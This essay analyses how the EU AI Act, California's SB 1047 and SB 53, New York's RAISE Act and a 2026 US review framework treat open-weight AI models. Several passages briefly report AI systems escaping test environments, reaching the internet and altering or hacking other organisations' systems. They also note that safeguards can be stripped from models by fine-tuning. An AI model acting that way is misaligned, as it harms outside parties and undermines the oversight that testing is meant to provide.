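Critics argue that the Act rewards open-washing, which means calling a model open source for legal or reputational benefit while withholding what openness requires. In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. The consultancy also complains that developers present models such as Llama as open while restricting their use.

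Maris blamed an unnamed large technology company for persuading lawmakers that open weights are enough. He understood the appeal, since the idea avoids hard questions about privacy and copyright in training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the code and detailed information about the data, but not always the data itself. A critic in the same discussion replied that developers acting in bad faith could exploit this definition too, and doubted that an "adequately detailed description" of data would lead to much openness.

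The guidelines handle restrictive licences well, denying the exemption to any company that bans commercial use or caps the number of users, whatever it calls its model. But they still let a company qualify if it publishes weights under a permissive licence without disclosing its dataset or training code. The mandatory summary of training content partly addresses this, but it describes the data without giving anyone access to it.

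### References to the Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs that developers were responding to the law. They collected Hugging Face's public models, datasets and demonstration apps created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. They searched for the Act's name or number in more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe each project), about a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes. Two people classified every match independently and agreed in 96% of cases. Many matches were false. The abbreviation "AIA", for example, is also the code for a language called Arosi.

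Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act, as did 41 discussions and 132 records of changes. Of these cards, 1,012 were model cards, and 955 of those contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two saying that the model complied or that its users had to ensure compliance. Nine cards across all types stated that the Act did not apply. One of them wrongly described the Commission's guide figure of 10^23 FLOP as a threshold in the Act itself. Users alleged violations in fifteen discussions, ten of them started by the same user. In another discussion, the owners of the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired both, partly to prepare for the Act.

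The researchers suspect that many developers rely on the open-source exemption, perhaps wrongly, since earlier research found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence. They did not test this explanation. The 0.033% figure is not a compliance rate, because many projects on the site are datasets, apps or small adaptations with no duties under Article 53, and a company can publish its training summary elsewhere. The study shows that few developers use their project pages to tell others how the law affects a model.

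### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change the main exemptions. The wording of Article 2(12) matches the earlier text printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, and the European Commission marks no amendments in Article 53. However, lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so the high-risk exception to Article 2(12) has little effect for now.

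On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine GPAI providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security and risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

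The Commission probably sent the copyright requests to some open-weight developers, since the copyright policy and the training summary are the main duties that still apply to open models. But it did not name the recipients, and Meta and Mistral, which both publish open-weight models, did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the best-known inquiry, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The inquiry does not concern open releases. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several organisations and researchers urged the EU to check what providers declare about their models,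 including their use of compute, on which the presumption of systemic risk depends. As of early December 2026, no fine or formal investigation over an open-weight release had become public.

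## Later American disputes and how safety advocates responded

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. It contained no exemption for open models, and critics attacked it for this until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California and New York have since enacted milder laws. The federal government has set up a voluntary testing scheme that reportedly excludes open models.

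### SB 1047 and its critics

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of that compute. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It excluded from these any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

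Developers of such models would have had the same basic duties whether or not they planned to publish the weights. Before training, they would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They would have been barred from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

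The testing duty would have been harder on open-weight developers. The safety protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include the removal of safeguards. A company that published its model's weights would have had to consider how dangerous the model was without its safeguards, unlike a company that kept its model on its own servers.

The shutdown duty, however, was easier on open-weight developers. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) explained in May that it applied only while a model remained in the developer's possession. The final text limited it to models and copies "controlled by a developer", and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that this excluded copies of released weights on other people's machines. Wiener had also rejected automatic liability, lawsuits by members of the public, and a licence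 requirement, which Harris had proposed in 2023.

Investors opposed the bill anyway. According to Fortune (2024), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "stifle open-source AI", and Wiener accused the firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of making inaccurate and inflammatory statements. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also said the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for misuse by others. She also objected to compulsory "kill switches", although Wiener had already said the requirement would not apply to released weights.

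Two signatories of the 2023 European paper joined the critics. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's plan for a public computing cluster but asked for major changes to its structure. They objected that:

- developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm, a standard the bill did not define clearly;
- developers could hardly certify what modified copies of their models would do;
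- a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have wide discretion over which models the law covered;
- the definition of an open-source model left out many models that developers release with legal or technical restrictions.

The letter compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak, since a ransom note is far less serious than the mass-casualty events the bill addressed. The complaint about modified copies is stronger, because a developer cannot test every change that strangers might make. The signatories wanted California to use a broader definition, whereas critics in Europe have mostly complained that the EU's is too loose.

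### What the amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill a week later. Calvin describes the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. They also eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its power to adjust the compute threshold to an existing state agency. Courts could impose most fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

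The amendments also protected people who adapt open models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would not count as a developer and would have no duties. Only their own spending counted, because many others may have already modified an open model. An earlier version had set the threshold at a quarter of the original training compute. thezvi pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this required the original developer to reveal how much compute it had used, so that others could tell whether they had exceeded the threshold. A fixed sum is simpler, since people usually know what they have spent.

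The amendments helped the company that published the original model less. Calvin explains that the company would be responsible for harm from a modified copy only if its own model had caused or materially enabled the harm. It would not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. But few criminals could build a model that cost over $100 million to train.

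The bill's wording on modified copies also probably contained a drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excluded almost every copy cheaply retrained to remove its safeguards, even though the testing duty covered any modification.

Dean Ball was still dissatisfied with the amended bill. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called it "a kind of purgatory for open models" and wished its supporters were more candid about where it was heading. He had a point about the direction, since developers would have found it harder to publish each new model as capabilities grew. Supporters who feared catastrophic misuse saw that as a reason to have the bill.

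### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that Newsom agreed that safety protocols were needed but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

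| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Tests before release | Required, with reasonable care | Developers follow and publish their own procedures | Developers follow and publish their own procedures |
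| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown duty | For models the developer controls | No | No |
| Exemption for open models | No | No | No |

SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), mentions open source only once, in an instruction that officials consult the "open-source community" when recommending changes to the definitions. The articles of New York's amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, do not mention it. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. A large developer that publishes weights must therefore also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, whatever licence it chooses. Smaller developers of frontier models need only publish basic facts (such as the model's intended uses), report serious incidents and avoid misleading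 statements about catastrophic risk.

Some details of SB 53 do suit open models. Developers must describe how they protect *unreleased* weights, but they can still publish others. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so someone who fine-tunes a published frontier model with little compute takes on no duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also omitted the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

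The thresholds already exclude most open projects. Neither law would cover Pythia-12B, OLMo 2 32B or even Llama 3.1 405B, which would need about 2.6 times as much training compute to reach the threshold. If Meta published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would have the same duties as a competitor with similar revenue that kept its weights closed.

New York's law exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original version also covered distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, but the amending bill left this test out. Hochul had announced that developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting incidents with models that others had modified.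 The amending bill contains no such provision, though it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

California did make the licence decisive in another field, age assurance. Its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask for users' ages when they set up accounts and to pass an age range to apps. Many versions of Linux, an open-source operating system, are made by volunteers and have no central accounts. Slater reports that legislators responded in 2026 with a bill that excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. He sees this as an example of his principle that duties should follow knowledge and control, and he explicitly rejects a general exemption for open projects. However, the licence is only a rough guide to control, because a company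 can run central accounts and still publish its software under an open licence.

### The federal review framework and Kimi K3

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to share previews of powerful models with the federal government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). While officials were working out the details, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, reports that even sceptical observers rated it roughly equal to the best public models of early 2026.

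On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and export restrictions. Companies that build on Chinese models, or sell the hardware to run them, had reason to fear restrictions.

That summer, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight AI. According to Slater, they argued that open models widen access, strengthen competition and contribute to security, and asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. The American campaign had much wealthier backers than the European group of six.

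*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and kept it secret. Most of what the public knows about its scope comes from anonymous sources. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that companies would submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing. Participation was voluntary, but executives considered it risky to refuse.

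Reports differ on which open models are exempt. Ramkumar and Hess (2026), the latter in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, both reported that the exemption covers those made by American companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cited three people familiar with the policy and described an exemption for open models without mentioning nationality. The difference may matter little for testing, because Chinese open models fall outside the framework either way if it covers only closed American models, as Ramkumar's sources suggest. But an exemption limited to American models would leave the government freer to take other measures against Chinese ones.

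The campaign's influence on this outcome is uncertain. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association, which he says were mainly trying to prevent restrictions on Chinese models. A simpler explanation is that officials wanted to test the most capable models and, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted, open models still trailed the best closed ones. The campaign may have made it easier to exempt open models, but nobody involved in the decision has publicly confirmed this.

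Open-source developers gained little influence over the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that they had largely been left out of the preview given to big companies, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. The text was still secret that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

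### The case for testing open models, and the replies

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a ban on open models but wants the government to test them. He regards publishing the weights as a separate business decision that does nothing to reduce the model's risks. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse the company from testing whether the new model might do the same. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

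One objection is that testing an open model achieves little, because users can remove its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, since a company that runs its own model can detect suspicious customers and cut them off. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI did something similar by training them to perform malicious tasks and measuring how dangerous they became.

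If a model fails, MacCarthy would prohibit its release and order platforms such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies not to distribute or run it. He accepts that some people would still obtain copies, just as some people obtain illegal guns, but expects the ban to keep the model away from ordinary users. He would rely on cooperation with China to deal with developers and servers abroad.

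Stout, writing three weeks before MacCarthy, raised legal and practical obstacles to such bans. Putting a foreign company on the export blacklist does not stop Americans from downloading its model, and the main law on emergency economic sanctions exempts informational materials. Stout proposed that companies police access to their own models, where they can spot fraudulent accounts and distillation attempts, and that open models remain available for cyberdefence. This is a strong objection to banning a model already in circulation, but a weaker one to testing American models before release. Monitoring customer accounts also cannot prevent misuse of a model that someone runs on their own hardware.

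AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a more general case for openness. It argues that vague liability and arbitrary thresholds deter open releases, and that governments should restrict a model only when there is good evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Its position still allows for mandatory evaluation by outsiders before release, with the findings shared with government institutes. This is consistent with MacCarthy's position on testing. The two differ mainly on how much evidence should be needed to block a release, and an exemption from testing would make that evidence harder to obtain.

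### Lessons that safety advocates have drawn

In *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the clearest case for judging models by their danger instead of their licence. They note that developers often cannot enforce their licences, as when Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited. They also found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, which makes "open-weight" a poor category for regulation. They propose release conditions that become stricter as capabilities grow.

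In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel present common standards partly as a way to protect openness, because a single serious misuse could turn the public against it. They suggest that developers might in future give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. Many open-source advocates would reject that idea, since such a model would no longer be open in the usual sense.

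Wiener and Calvin both credited discussions with open-source developers for changes to SB 1047. But Wiener's May letter shows that many of these meetings happened only after the bill drew attention online, months after he published an outline and introduced the text. Earlier meetings would probably have settled the rules for fine-tuning sooner and avoided some of the hostility, but they would probably not have won over critics who objected to any responsibility for modified copies.

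The shift by SB 1047's supporters from liability to transparency also has to be inferred from their actions. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047, which could have blocked releases, and SB 53, which required disclosure instead. The Assembly committee's analysis attributes the change to Newsom's veto and the experts' report, so opposition from open-source developers was at most one cause. Disclosure was easier to pass and treated open and closed models more evenly, but it gave up the power to stop a dangerous release. Ordinary negligence law still applies, as Wiener had emphasised during the debate over SB 1047.

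California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Distillation makes this more likely because it can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. New York's original distillation test might have covered such a model, whether or not its developer published the weights.
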